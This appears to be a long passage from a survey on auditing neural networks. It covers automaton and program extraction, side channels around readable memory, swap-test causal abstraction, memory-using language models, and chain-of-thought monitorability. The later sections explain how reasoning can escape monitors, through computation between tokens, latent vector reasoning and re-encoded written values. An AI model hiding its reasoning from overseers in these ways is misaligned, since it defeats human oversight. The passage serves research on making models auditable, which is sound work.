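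Researchers have extracted finite machines from recurrent networks for decades. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019), which compares the two, cites a 1996 paper on extracting rules from recurrent networks. Most of this work concerns automata that read a string and accept or reject it, and that have no memory they can write to.

The method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) runs the network on chosen strings and builds an automaton that fits the results. It then searches for a counterexample, a string that the network and the automaton classify differently, and uses it to correct the automaton. When a network's behaviour matched a small automaton, the method usually found one in seconds or tens of seconds, and the automaton agreed with the network on over 99% of strings. The counterexamples can also reveal wrong patterns that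 a network has learned.

If an extracted automaton agrees with the network on 99% of strings, an auditor might prove that the automaton recognises exactly the right strings while the network still misclassifies one in a hundred. Papazov and colleagues face the same gap between machine and network.

The clustering method more closely resembles the state merging in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022), which starts with many separate states taken from sample strings and combines those that appear equivalent. State merging recovered faithful automata for all the Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages. Extraction worked better when the network kept training after it had learned the language perfectly, because the extra training compressed its internal states. The sharpening stage of Papazov and colleagues uses extra training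 for a similar purpose, but adds a penalty designed to produce the effect.

### Programs from transformers

Transformers have no single state that passes from step to step, so researchers usually extract a program from them instead of an automaton. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) makes this possible by restricting the network before training. A Transformer Program stores all its information in named variables. Each attention head reads particular variables, applies a rule such as "find the previous position", and writes its result to a new variable. During training, the network learns probabilities over the possible variables and rules. The method then fixes each choice to its most likely option and converts the network to Python code that behaves identically to the network with those choices fixed.

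In one example, the task was to read a string such as a1b2b2a and output the number that had followed the final letter when it appeared earlier in the string, here 1. The program used two heads. At each position, the first head recorded the symbol just before it. The second searched for a number whose recorded symbol was the current letter. The program was correct on every test string.

Even exact code may not be a sensible algorithm. A program of about 300 lines for sorting up to eight symbols was over 99% accurate, but it relied on various rules of thumb. For example, one head looked for a 1 when filling the first places in the list and for a 4 when filling later ones.

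Lee and colleagues, who found the counting program that failed on seven 4s, also studied one that ranks values by how often they appear. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. They traced how it chose the second value. One operation correctly counted four 4s. Before the program used that count, 3 scored 15.894 and 4 scored 15.797. The count then lowered 3's score by 8.584 and 4's by only 1.445, so the program chose 4 again. Lee and colleagues found exactly where the answer went wrong, but they did not work out the overall method of the program, which has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components.

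Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They translate the whole network into a variant of RASP, the language that Tracr compiles. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its activations, can be replaced by simpler linear ones. They then remove every part with little effect on the answers and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations.

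The translation of a network that finds the most frequent letter in a string had 16,201,616 lines, and three remained after the removal. The three-line program calculates each letter's share of the string and outputs the letter with the largest share. The sorting program looks for the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote.

Successful extraction depended heavily on whether the network generalised to inputs longer than those in training. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, some networks did, and Huang and colleagues could extract programs from them. They could not extract programs from networks that failed on longer inputs. Of 17 formal languages, they succeeded for nine of the 14 where the network generalised and for none of the other three. A failed extraction is therefore a warning sign for an auditor, but it does not prove that the network lacks a simple algorithm.

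Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if, on at least 90% of sampled inputs, the program gave the same output as the network at every position that counted in training. This is a much looser link than the one between a Transformer Program and its code. A three-line program may be easy to prove correct, but the network could still give a different output on up to one in ten sampled inputs. *Weights to Code* (2026) also aims to produce readable programs that people can verify, and extracts them from a specially designed "Discrete Transformer".

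### What limits the size of an extracted machine

Clustering can recover only the transitions that occur in the recorded runs, and larger machines have more transitions to cover. For decimal multiplication, 1,645 of the 2,000 recorded inputs were chosen to exercise the steps of the multiplication method, which an auditor could not have done without already knowing that method.

Sharpening failed earlier, during training. The softmax controllers could not fit even very small sets of decimal traces, because their probabilities became extreme too soon and the gradients vanished. Learning from traces also has a theoretical limit. Papazov and Flammarion proved in earlier work that no algorithm can learn every expert if the number and length of the traces can grow only polynomially with the expert's number of states.

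Proving a large machine correct also takes more work. The proof for decimal multiplication has 207 phases, compared with 27 for binary addition, and someone has to find the invariants for each new algorithm. For short inputs, an automatic solver can check a program without this step. Lee and colleagues used one on a Transformer Program that counts how many values share the same frequency. Checking inputs of length seven took about 100 minutes. At length eight the solver had not finished after eight hours, so they ran the program on every input of that length instead.

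Depth is a particular problem with transformers because it makes the extracted program much longer. Huang and colleagues' translation of a network with one layer and four heads has 56 lines, while their translation of one with four layers and four heads per layer has over 16 million. They prune in stages to avoid writing out the whole program, but they doubt that a simple program could describe an entire language model. They think it more plausible that such a model contains small programs for particular tasks.

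A universal interpreter avoids part of the problem because its controller doesn't grow with the program on the grid. One of the training programs was a Turing machine with 21 states, and the 4,335-parameter controller later ran a version with 2,001 states. The proof for the extracted interpreter covers programs of every size, but an auditor still has to read the program itself, as with Loom.

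## Information that bypasses the readable state

The proofs of Papazov and colleagues apply to the trained networks only under unproved assumptions. Networks with a readable memory have a similar problem, because a log of memory cells and module calls can be accurate at every step and still omit information that changes the answer.

### Routes around the memory

Besides carrying data in its hidden vector h, a recurrent controller may be able to answer without reading the memory at all. In the DNC, as Csordás and Schmidhuber write it, the output y is a sum of two terms:

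y = W₁h + W₂r

Here r contains the vectors that the heads have just read, and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. The first term goes straight from the controller to the output. Suppose it contributes 3 to the score for one output bit, and the memory term contributes −1. The network outputs a 1 because the total is 2, although the memory term alone would have produced a 0. An auditor can calculate both terms at every step. But a large first term doesn't prove that the network didn't use its memory, because the controller also receives the vectors read at the previous step, and h may contain them.

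Soft addresses can also carry information that a log of top addresses omits. Suppose cell 1 holds 0 and cell 2 holds 1. The weightings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) both appear as "cell 1" in the log, but the head reads 0.1 with the first and 0.2 with the second, and the controller can respond differently to each value.

A cell can also hold more than its apparent purpose requires. Graves and colleagues tested the NTM on an associative recall task, where each item was three six-bit vectors and a marker separated the items. The NTM wrote to memory whenever it received a marker, and it wrote a different vector each time. They concluded that this vector was a compressed summary of the item just before the marker. When the network later received an item as a query, it recomputed the summary, used it as a lookup key and moved one cell forward to the next item. An auditor who labelled those cells "marker"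 would have missed the data that the lookup depended on.

Finally, the decoder that turns the last state into an answer may do part of the computation. A large decoder that receives the original list along with the state could sort the list without using the state. An auditor can check for this by giving the decoder the original list with a state from an unrelated run. If it still returns the correct order, the decoder did not need the state.

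### How much could pass

Discrete Neural Insertion Sort allows each node six possible states, so a node's state carries at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. A hidden vector of 128 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can carry up to 128 × 32 = 4,096 bits.

Sixteen items have 16! possible orders, so recording the correct one takes about 44.3 bits. A single hidden vector can hold more than 90 times that many. The six-state labels of all 16 nodes hold at most 41.4 bits in total, which is too few to distinguish every possible order. In a correct run they carry only 6.9 bits, because the loop positions of insertion sort on 16 items have only 120 valid combinations.

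The 2.6-bit limit per node depends on the network using only the six named states. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, the network stores each state as a four-bit code and predicts the four bits separately, so a node could in principle produce any of 16 codes. That would raise the limit to 4 bits per node and 64 bits for the list, enough to hold the whole order. The trained network produced only correct codes in its tests, but an auditor should log the bits as well as the state names. The numbers being sorted also pass from step to step and are not counted in this limit, but they affect the network's control decisions only through comparison bits.

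All these figures are upper limits, and real networks may pass much less information. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo trained several kinds of recurrent network to remember 64 random numbers. The networks could reconstruct the numbers almost perfectly only if they had at least 64 hidden units, which suggests a capacity of about one number per unit. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) gives a far lower figure for recalling random sequences of symbols, a little over 0.5 bits per neuron at best. At that rate, 128 neurons would hold about 64 bits, enough to store the order of 16 items. These limits are too high to rule out a side channel in an ordinary controller, and finding out whether a network uses one takes an experiment.

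### Networks that use the side channels

In the benchmark's insertion-sort network, described earlier, the hidden vectors often contained the sorted order while the reported states were still wrong. This is some evidence that information can bypass the readable state.

In *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Taguchi and Tsuruoka (2018) trained ten Neural Turing Machines with LSTM controllers to copy sequences of up to 20 vectors. Only three learned to do it perfectly. The other seven got part of the output right without reading the cells where they had written the data, because their controllers were answering from their own small internal memory.

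Taguchi and Tsuruoka responded by splitting the controller's output in two. The recurrent vector h still controls the heads. The final answer, however, depends only on the data read from memory and on a second vector h′, which the controller calculates from the current input and the previous read without using its own past activations. The controller can therefore use its history to decide where to read, but cannot send that history straight to the output. These are the average bit error rates for the NTM, with the number of perfect networks out of ten in brackets:

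| Task | LSTM controller | Feedforward controller | Split LSTM controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 11.0% (3) | 0.0% (10) | 0.0% (10) |
| Reverse | 8.9% (2) | 10.0% (6) | 7.8% (3) |
| Swap neighbouring items | 9.6% (5) | 4.5% (3) | 0.0% (10) |
| Odd positions first | 5.7% (3) | 3.2% (1) | 0.0% (10) |
| Repeated copy | 0.9% (5) | 1.0% (8) | 0.0% (10) |
| Priority sort | 7.5% (0) | 11.2% (0) | 8.2% (0) |

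Closing the direct route usually helped, but it could also push the information into the memory cells. With a simpler recurrent controller, the split design had an error rate of 15.2% when reversing sequences, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary design. In a typical failure, the network wrote to several cells at each step and did not read the items back in reverse order, yet its output was still partly right. Taguchi and Tsuruoka suggest that the controller kept some of the sequence in its own activations and sent it to the output through several memory cells. All the data then passed through the external memory, as the designers intended, but the log of addresses did not match any sensible method of reversing a list.

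Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018) tried a milder remedy for the DNC in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*. Their "bypass dropout" randomly switches off part of the direct path from the controller to the output during training, which pushes the network to start using its memory earlier. Dropout normally stops when training ends, so the path is open again in the finished network, and an auditor would still have to measure how much information passes through it.

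### Concepts with extra decimals

Concept bottleneck models compute their answers from named concepts, as the network of Georgiev and colleagues does, and have a similar weakness. The decimal values they give those concepts can carry extra information, a problem researchers call concept leakage.

Suppose a graph network has a single concept, "has been visited", but is trained to report each node's distance from the start. It could give the concept a value p of 0.99 for nodes one step away, 0.98 for nodes two steps away, and so on. An output layer could then calculate the distance as 100(1 − p). Someone who rounds p would see "visited" for all these nodes and could not explain how the network calculated the distance.

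*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that learned concepts encode information beyond their definitions, and that the obvious remedies do not fully prevent this leakage. One way to detect it is to replace the predicted concepts, which are decimals, with the true ones, which are 0s and 1s. More accurate concepts should improve the answers. If the answers get worse, the network probably depended on extra information in the decimals, although it may also perform poorly because the new values are more extreme than those it was trained on.

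### What it costs to close the channels

A feedforward controller carries no activations from step to step, but with this type of controller the NTM needed eight read heads and eight write heads to get its best sorting results. Graves and colleagues point out that a feedforward controller can also imitate a recurrent one by reading and writing the same memory location at every step. The vector that a recurrent controller would keep internally is then stored where an auditor can find it, though someone still has to decode it.

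Removing the controller's memory does not always improve accuracy. On six kinds of bAbI question, the DNC had a mean error of 15.0% with an LSTM controller and 19.1% with a feedforward one. Taguchi and Tsuruoka's split LSTM controller had a mean error of 3.2%, but its training was less stable, and good results depended on stopping training at the right time.

ForgetNet applies the same idea to networks trained on hints by removing the hidden vector that passes between steps. Its gated version lets some of that vector through, and even a nearly closed gate can pass information. A gate of 0.001 turns 500 into 0.5 and 501 into 0.501, which a later layer can still distinguish. An auditor would therefore have to set the gate to exactly 0 and check that the network behaves the same. Adding the gate can also reduce accuracy. On depth-first search, the gated version scored 74.3%, compared with 97.1%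 for plain ForgetNet.

A discrete bottleneck removes the decimals as well. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested the bottleneck's contribution by removing only that part of their design. The network still kept numbers such as edge lengths separate from the states, but it did no better than the baselines on any task. The design also has the drawbacks described earlier, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova cannot guarantee that training with hints will always find the correct transitions, though it was quite robust in their experiments.

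### Tests with a loop index

When a channel can't be closed, an auditor can test whether the network uses it. A loop index is a good target for this test because changing it has precise consequences.

Leon's sorting program keeps an index i and a pass limit p in memory. One module takes the numbers in cells i and i + 1, puts the smaller one on the left and adds 1 to i. At the end of each pass, another module reduces p by 1 and sets i back to 1. If the list is 5, 2, 4, 3, the first step changes the list to 2, 5, 4, 3 and i to 2.

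Suppose we now change i from 2 to 3. The program skips a comparison and moves on to the last pair, which gives 2, 5, 3, 4. The next pass is shorter, so it swaps 5 and 3 but never reaches the 4, and the program ends with 2, 3, 5, 4. This particular wrong answer is better evidence than an ordinary failure, since random damage would be unlikely to produce it.

Leon's machine has no hidden state, so it should pass this test. Now imagine a trained network with a recurrent controller that appears to run the same program. These are some experiments an auditor could do after the first comparison:

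| Change | Final list | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Set the index cell to 3 | 2, 3, 5, 4 | The network gets its position from the cell |
| Set the index cell to 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | It gets its position elsewhere, or corrects the change |
| Insert a controller vector from a run where i = 3 | 2, 3, 5, 4 | It keeps its position in the controller |
| Reset the controller and keep the memory | 2, 3, 4, 5 | The memory was enough to finish this run |
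| Reset the controller and keep the memory | Any other list | The controller held something necessary, or the reset itself caused the failure |
| Replace all the cells with those from a run on 9, 6, 8, 7 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | Nothing the network needed from the old list was in the controller |

Resetting the controller can itself cause a failure because it combines a controller vector from the start of a run with a memory from the middle, and that combination may never have occurred in training. A fairer test replaces the controller vector with one from another run that has reached the same index with different numbers. If the first run then fails, its original controller vector probably held information about its own list.

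Changing part of a network and seeing no effect is also ambiguous, because the network may normally use that part but compensate for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports such "self-repair" in language models. It also sets out the general theory behind these experiments, which treats the steps of a network's calculation as a chain of causes. An intervention, written do(Z = z′), sets one variable to a new value regardless of its usual causes and lets everything after it run as normal.

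When a network stores the same information in several places, an experiment that swaps that information has to change every copy. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) tests whether a network stores pairs of neighbouring symbols. In the sequence A, B, C, the symbol B belongs to both AB and BC, so swapping B for another symbol meant replacing both pairs. The replacements had to come from a sequence where the new symbol was also between A and C.

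If the index isn't stored in its own memory cell, an auditor can look for a direction in the activations that tracks it. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) does this for a running count in transformers. The researchers estimated how first-layer activations change as the count rises, added a multiple of that change to the activations, and measured the effect on the prediction. They also intervened at two positions at once to test whether the effects added up, as they should for a count.

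### Causal abstraction

These tests are all partial checks of one condition, called causal abstraction. Let s be the complete state of the network, x the next input, F one step of the network and G one step of the algorithm. A map τ translates network states into algorithm states. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(F(s, x)) = G(τ(s), x)

and if this also holds for the states that interventions create. In words, translating the state and then running the algorithm must give the same result as running the network and then translating.

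A side channel can make the equation fail. Suppose two network states translate to the same algorithm state, but on the same input they lead to states with different translations. The right-hand side is then the same for both, but the left-hand side differs, so no algorithm G can satisfy the equation with that map. One such pair refutes the proposed reading. Passing swap tests proves the reading correct only if there are few enough states to test them all or a proof covers the untested ones.

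The map τ can ignore details that never matter. Suppose a network stores its index as a decimal number, and τ rounds it to the nearest whole number. If each step adds exactly 1, then 3.02 becomes 4.02, then 5.02, and the extra 0.02 is harmless. But if each step also doubles the error, the index goes from 3.02 to 4.04, 5.08, 6.16, 7.32 and 8.64. The last value rounds to 9 instead of 8. A test of the first step alone would find nothing wrong, so the auditor needs to follow a run for many steps or prove that errors stay small.

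### What swaps revealed in counting networks

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) reports swap tests on networks that had learned to count. Each network received between 1 and 20 items and then had to output the same number of response symbols. A simple program can do this with a single count, adding one for each item, subtracting one for each response, and stopping when the count reaches zero.

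In an LSTM with 20 hidden units, two neurons visibly tracked this count. But when Grant and colleagues copied both neurons' values from one run into another, the network produced the right number of further symbols in only 39.9% of cases. Its errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. Swapping activity along a single learned direction, which combined many neurons, gave the right number in 82.6% of cases. An auditor relying on the two neurons could have read the count but explained only part of the network's behaviour.

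The swaps also became less reliable as the numbers grew, or when the two runs had very different counts. The networks had a usable count, but it behaved more like a quantity on a scale than an exact whole number.

Choosing a more flexible map can make the results look better but harder to interpret. Another program for this task keeps separate counts of items and responses, and stops when they are equal. For some of the networks, swaps guided by a general linear map matched both this program and the single-count program more than 95% of the time. This is possible because the single count is the difference between the other two. After five items and two responses, the single count is 5 − 2 = 3. The swaps showed that researchers could control the network through either set of counts, but not which program described it better. A different program matched only 72.2% of the time in one group of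 networks.

Small transformers solved the task without keeping a running count. Grant and colleagues took the entire vector that a two-layer transformer had computed at its latest position and replaced it with one from another run. In 96.4% of cases, the network continued as if nothing had been swapped. If that vector had been the network's state, it should have continued like the other run. Instead, the network was recalculating what it needed from the earlier positions at every step. Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer needs another attention layer for each successive update of a running state, so two layers could not have maintained a count over a long sequence. An auditor's record of such a network would have to include all the earlier positions it can still attend to in order to be complete.

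## Language models that use an explicit memory

A large language model, like the small transformers that Grant and colleagues tested, recalculates what it needs from the earlier positions in its input. Those positions hold tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so part of its record is already in plain text. Some systems also let the model send commands to an outside memory or take in the results of a separate module. What an auditor can log depends on the arrangement:

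| Arrangement | Exact log | Open to interpretation | Stays inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model runs code or uses an outside store | Commands, variables and retrieved text | Whether retrieved text affected the next step | Why the model chose a command |
| The model has an algorithmic module attached | Module inputs, and results if the module returns plain values | Vectors that the module returns in place of values | How the model combines the results with the text |
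| The model writes out its reasoning | Every token | What the tokens mean to the model | Calculations between one token and the next |

### A controller that writes code

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) use a language model much like the controller in a Neural Random-Access Machine. A Python session holds the user's prompt as a variable, and the model starts with only a short description of it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code, the session runs it and updates the variables, and the model receives the length and beginning of the printed output. This repeats until the code sets a variable called Final, whose value is the answer.

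The code can also call a language model on parts of the prompt. For example, this program looks for the most negative review in a list:

```
worst = 0
for i in range(1, len(reviews)):
    reply = llm_query("Which is more negative, A or B?"
                      + " A: " + reviews[worst]
                      + " B: " + reviews[i])
    if reply == "B":
        worst = i
```

Here i is the loop index and worst serves as the running minimum. An auditor can read both at every step, and the session executes the loop exactly. The loop invariant is that reviews[worst] is the most negative review so far, but it holds only if the neural network's replies are right. The log contains each question and reply, but not the calculation that connects them.

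Small error rates add up over a long run, as with the trained data modules of Tanneberg and colleagues. With 500 reviews and a 99.5% chance that each reply is right, only about 8% of runs have no wrong reply, if the errors are independent. Some wrong replies do no harm, for instance when the most negative review comes later in the list.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on a task that requires a model to compare nearly all pairs of entries in a long list. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.1% on its own, 43.9% with the Python session, and 58.0% when its code could also call a smaller model. Allowing those calls to make further calls, up to three levels deep, raised the score to 76.0%. But with Qwen3-Coder, an open model, a second level lowered the score on a related task from 48.0% to 26.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute its trouble with deeper calls to frequent syntax errors, which an auditor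 would find in the log.

The code can also show which method a model used. Qwen3-Coder had other models classify the entries line by line when it could call them, and searched for keywords when it couldn't. The two methods may give the same answer on an easy list, but their code is clearly different.

A log of the variables does not show which of them reached the model. The setup in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) has a command that lists every variable in the session, but the setup cuts off printed output after 20,000 characters, so an auditor needs the truncated printouts as well as the variables.

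*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a model whose input at each step is easier to reconstruct. Special tokens mark the start and end of each call. A call opens a new frame that contains only the question, and a return closes that frame and adds the answer to the calling frame. An auditor can replay these tokens to recover the model's exact input at any step. The fresh frame resembles the blank hidden state with which the Neural Programmer-Interpreter starts each subprogram. But the finite check that Cai and colleagues used would not work here, because a frame can contain any text and nobody can list all the cases.

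Dale Schuurmans and colleagues have proved that a language model with an external memory can compute anything that is computable. A system can have this power whether or not people can follow its steps. Suppose one machine stores its numbers as plain digits, and another scrambles each number before storing it and unscrambles it after reading it. Both compute the same functions, but an auditor would need to know how the numbers were scrambled to read the second machine's memory. The proofs also don't show which program a model will run for a given request.

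### Whether the model uses what it retrieves

Many agents (language models that carry out tasks over several steps) store notes from earlier tasks. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such notes affect behaviour, using 13 models and four agent designs. Some notes were full records of successful runs, and others were short summaries of lessons. The researchers removed the notes, replaced them with irrelevant ones, shuffled the steps in the records and corrupted the summaries.

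Changing the full records usually made the agents much less successful, so the agents depended on them. Changing the summaries usually made little difference. In one design that stored only summaries, removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks tested, but replacing their content with meaningless symbols such as "%$#&" had little effect. The agent evidently benefited from having text in that place, but not from the summaries' content.

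A log of this agent's memory would be exact and easy to read, but anyone who assumed that the agent followed its notes would misunderstand its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They suggest that many summaries are too vague to guide an action, that models give more weight to nearby text than to retrieved text, and that some tasks need no notes because the model has already learned enough to do them.

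*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) builds a similar test into the agent. Before using a stored note, the system compares the model's behaviour without the note, with it, and with an altered version. This gives an auditor evidence of each note's effect, but only on the current task.

Other designs connect the memory more closely to the network. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes a language model with a table of facts that people can extend without retraining. It also has a memory made of learned vectors, and a router sets how much weight this second memory gets for each token. An auditor can list the facts in the table but would need a decoder for the vectors. According to the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), editable memory banks make stored knowledge easier to inspect than ordinary feedforward weights do, and let people change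 particular entries. This also allows a direct causal test, in which an auditor changes one fact and checks whether the answers that should depend on it change too.

### A graph network as an internal tool

Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, attached a graph network to a language model with 70 million parameters. Their system, TransNAR, receives each problem twice, once as text and once as a graph. The graph network has already learned the 30 CLRS algorithms, and its weights stay frozen while the language model trains. Extra layers let each token look up information in the graph network's vectors:

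r = Σ a(i)·V·g(i)

Here g(i) is the vector for node i, V is a learned matrix, and the attention weights a(i) add up to 1. This is soft addressing, with graph nodes as the memory cells. The model uses a similar lookup for the edges.

Bounsi and colleagues trained TransNAR on problems of sizes 4, 8 and 12 and tested it on sizes 10, 12 and 14. It beat the same language model without the graph network on most algorithms, and its lead exceeded 20 percentage points in several families of algorithms on sizes not used in training. It did no better on four tasks that involve searching for a position in a list, including binary search and finding the minimum. Bounsi and colleagues suspect that the system cannot handle positions that were absent from training, or that the extra layers have trouble decoding the graph network's final vectors.

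They describe the graph network as an "internal tool" that communicates through vectors so that it doesn't have to use plain tokens, which an auditor could have read as a log of the exchange. A hint decoder could translate the graph network's vectors into states of an algorithm, but the language model receives the vectors themselves and may use information in them that the decoder leaves out.

Swapping in graph vectors from a different input would help to settle this. Suppose the text asks the model to sort 5, 2, 4, but the graph vectors come from a run on 1, 2, 3, which is already in order. A model that takes the numbers from the text and their order from the graph should output 5, 2, 4. If it outputs 2, 4, 5, it got the order from somewhere other than the graph.

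The connection in Saldyt and Kambhampati's LLaMA system is easier to read because its compiled programs take their inputs from registers and return results to them. An auditor could use the register values to see whether a failed sort began with the wrong letters or went wrong later. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) again pairs a language model with a graph network, here to plan routes for several agents at once.

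### Written reasoning as working memory

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that this text is best understood as the state of a computation. If S is the text so far and M(S) is the token that the model produces from it, the next state is the two joined together:

S′ = S + M(S)

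Only the text carries information from one step to the next. Models cache earlier activations to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the text. Apart from the random choice among likely tokens, the text therefore determines what happens next, so it is a complete state in the same sense as the minimum program's index and running minimum.

However, a complete state can leave out the calculation that produced it. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers as an example, a sequence that starts 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can work out the 42 by multiplying pairs of earlier numbers and adding the results:

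1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

A shorter program multiplies the latest number by a fraction that depends on its position. At this step the fraction equals 3, and 14 × 3 = 42. Both programs write the same sequence, so a reader cannot tell from the written state which one ran.

The model may also use the text differently from how a person would read it. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. Its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work as well as before, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would misread all of them.

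Whether the written values drive later steps is a matter for experiment. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and on finding the route through a grid with the largest total, moving only right or down. For the grid, the model writes the best total for each square:

best(i, j) = max(best(i − 1, j), best(i, j − 1)) + value(i, j)

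In a grid with 1 and 3 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row, the best totals are 1 and 4 in the top row and 3 and 8 in the bottom row. If we change the written total of 3 to 6, a model that uses that total should finish with max(4, 6) + 4 = 10.

Zhu and colleagues made changes of this kind, and later steps often changed as predicted. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was calculating 8493 × 7, its result changed from 59,451 to 59,471. The changes had the predicted effect less often in multiplication than in the grid task, and the most common reason was that the model took a shortcut. In one case, the model was multiplying 7967 by the digit 1. Changing a written carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit, but the model still gave 7967 as the result, apparently because it copied the number directly. The written carries were readable, and correct in the unaltered run,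 but the result did not depend on them.

Zhu and colleagues also removed the ordinary words from the training examples, leaving only numbers and symbols, and the model did about as well as before. Its performance on these tasks therefore depended mostly on the intermediate values, not on the sentences around them.

### How much can happen between two tokens

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how long a calculation can run without passing through something readable. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations and count the steps in the longest chain between two readable points. Multiplying two numbers counts as one step, while adding eight numbers counts as three, because the circuit can add them in pairs, add the four sums in pairs, and then add the last two.

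For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the upper limit for a text of T tokens is:

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

At the model's maximum text length, the limit is 11,662, and doubling the length adds only 20. The smallest model analysed, with about a billion parameters, has a limit of 4,490. These figures are upper limits on the serial calculation that could fit between tokens, and a trained model may do less.

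The choice of memory affects depth much more than the length of the text does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a memory with readable contents leaves the depth unchanged. If the memory stores activation vectors instead, the depth has no limit, because the model can read a vector, process it further and write it back any number of times.

A model's measured depth can depend heavily on which of its states someone decides to count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines a whole block of text over several rounds. The upper limit on its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if its intermediate states count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a fixed rule based on whether a component started out producing human language and still does.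 Researchers can apply the rule before training, but ordinary later training doesn't affect the measure, so it would miss a gradual change in what the words mean when the model uses them.

Evidence is growing that models use the computation available between tokens. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) link the ability to reason without written steps to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, reason better without writing anything down. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability.

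Wang and colleagues say that some architectural changes have the same effect. In September 2026, Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* described concern over a news report that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which can repeat its layers before it writes the next token.

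This means that an auditor with the full transcript may see fewer and fewer of the algorithm's steps. If a model finds the smallest of ten numbers before it writes anything, the text contains no index or running minimum. The transcript still holds everything that passes from one token to the next, but the algorithm's state exists only inside the network.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some models are designed to reason without writing out their steps. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two such designs, Coconut and CODI. At each reasoning step, the model feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token. The models in the study took six of these steps before answering.

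On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when Dilgren and Wiegreffe skipped the vector steps entirely. Earlier work had suggested that the vectors carried out a search through many possibilities at once. The vectors may have done some searching, but it had little effect on the answers. On school arithmetic problems, the models did need at least some of the vector steps, so the researchers tried to decode those steps.

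The researchers used the model's own output layer, which scores every token in its vocabulary, to find the ten tokens closest to each vector. One problem asks how long someone spends on three crosswords of 10 minutes each and eight sudokus of 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, and 30, 40 and 70 appeared at successive points in the vectors. Across the four models, they found a complete expected solution in 65% to 93% of correct answers and 24% to 36% of wrong ones, counting numbers from the question as available inputs. Solutions taken from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the method did not simply detect any solution it was tested for.

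A second method does not require knowing the solution in advance. It proposes a step such as 5 × 8 = 40, changes the 8 in the question to a 9, and checks whether the decoded 40 becomes 45. For the smaller Coconut model, this method found a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The test shows that the decoded number changes with the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses that number to reach its answer. Testing that would require changing the vector itself.

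*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses a simple linear map to reconstruct written steps from a model's latent reasoning vectors. Adjusting the vectors along directions found by such probes improves the model's reasoning. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) trains a decoder together with the vectors. For about half of the questions, the decoded text contains every expected intermediate result in the right order, a higher share than for the models it was compared with.

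Designers can also fix the encoding in advance. Zhu and colleagues replaced written numbers with vectors that have ten positions for each digit. The vector for 42 has a 1 at the position for "2" in the units and another at the position for "4" in the tens. Accuracy on multiplication barely changed, and an auditor who knows the layout can read the number without training a decoder.

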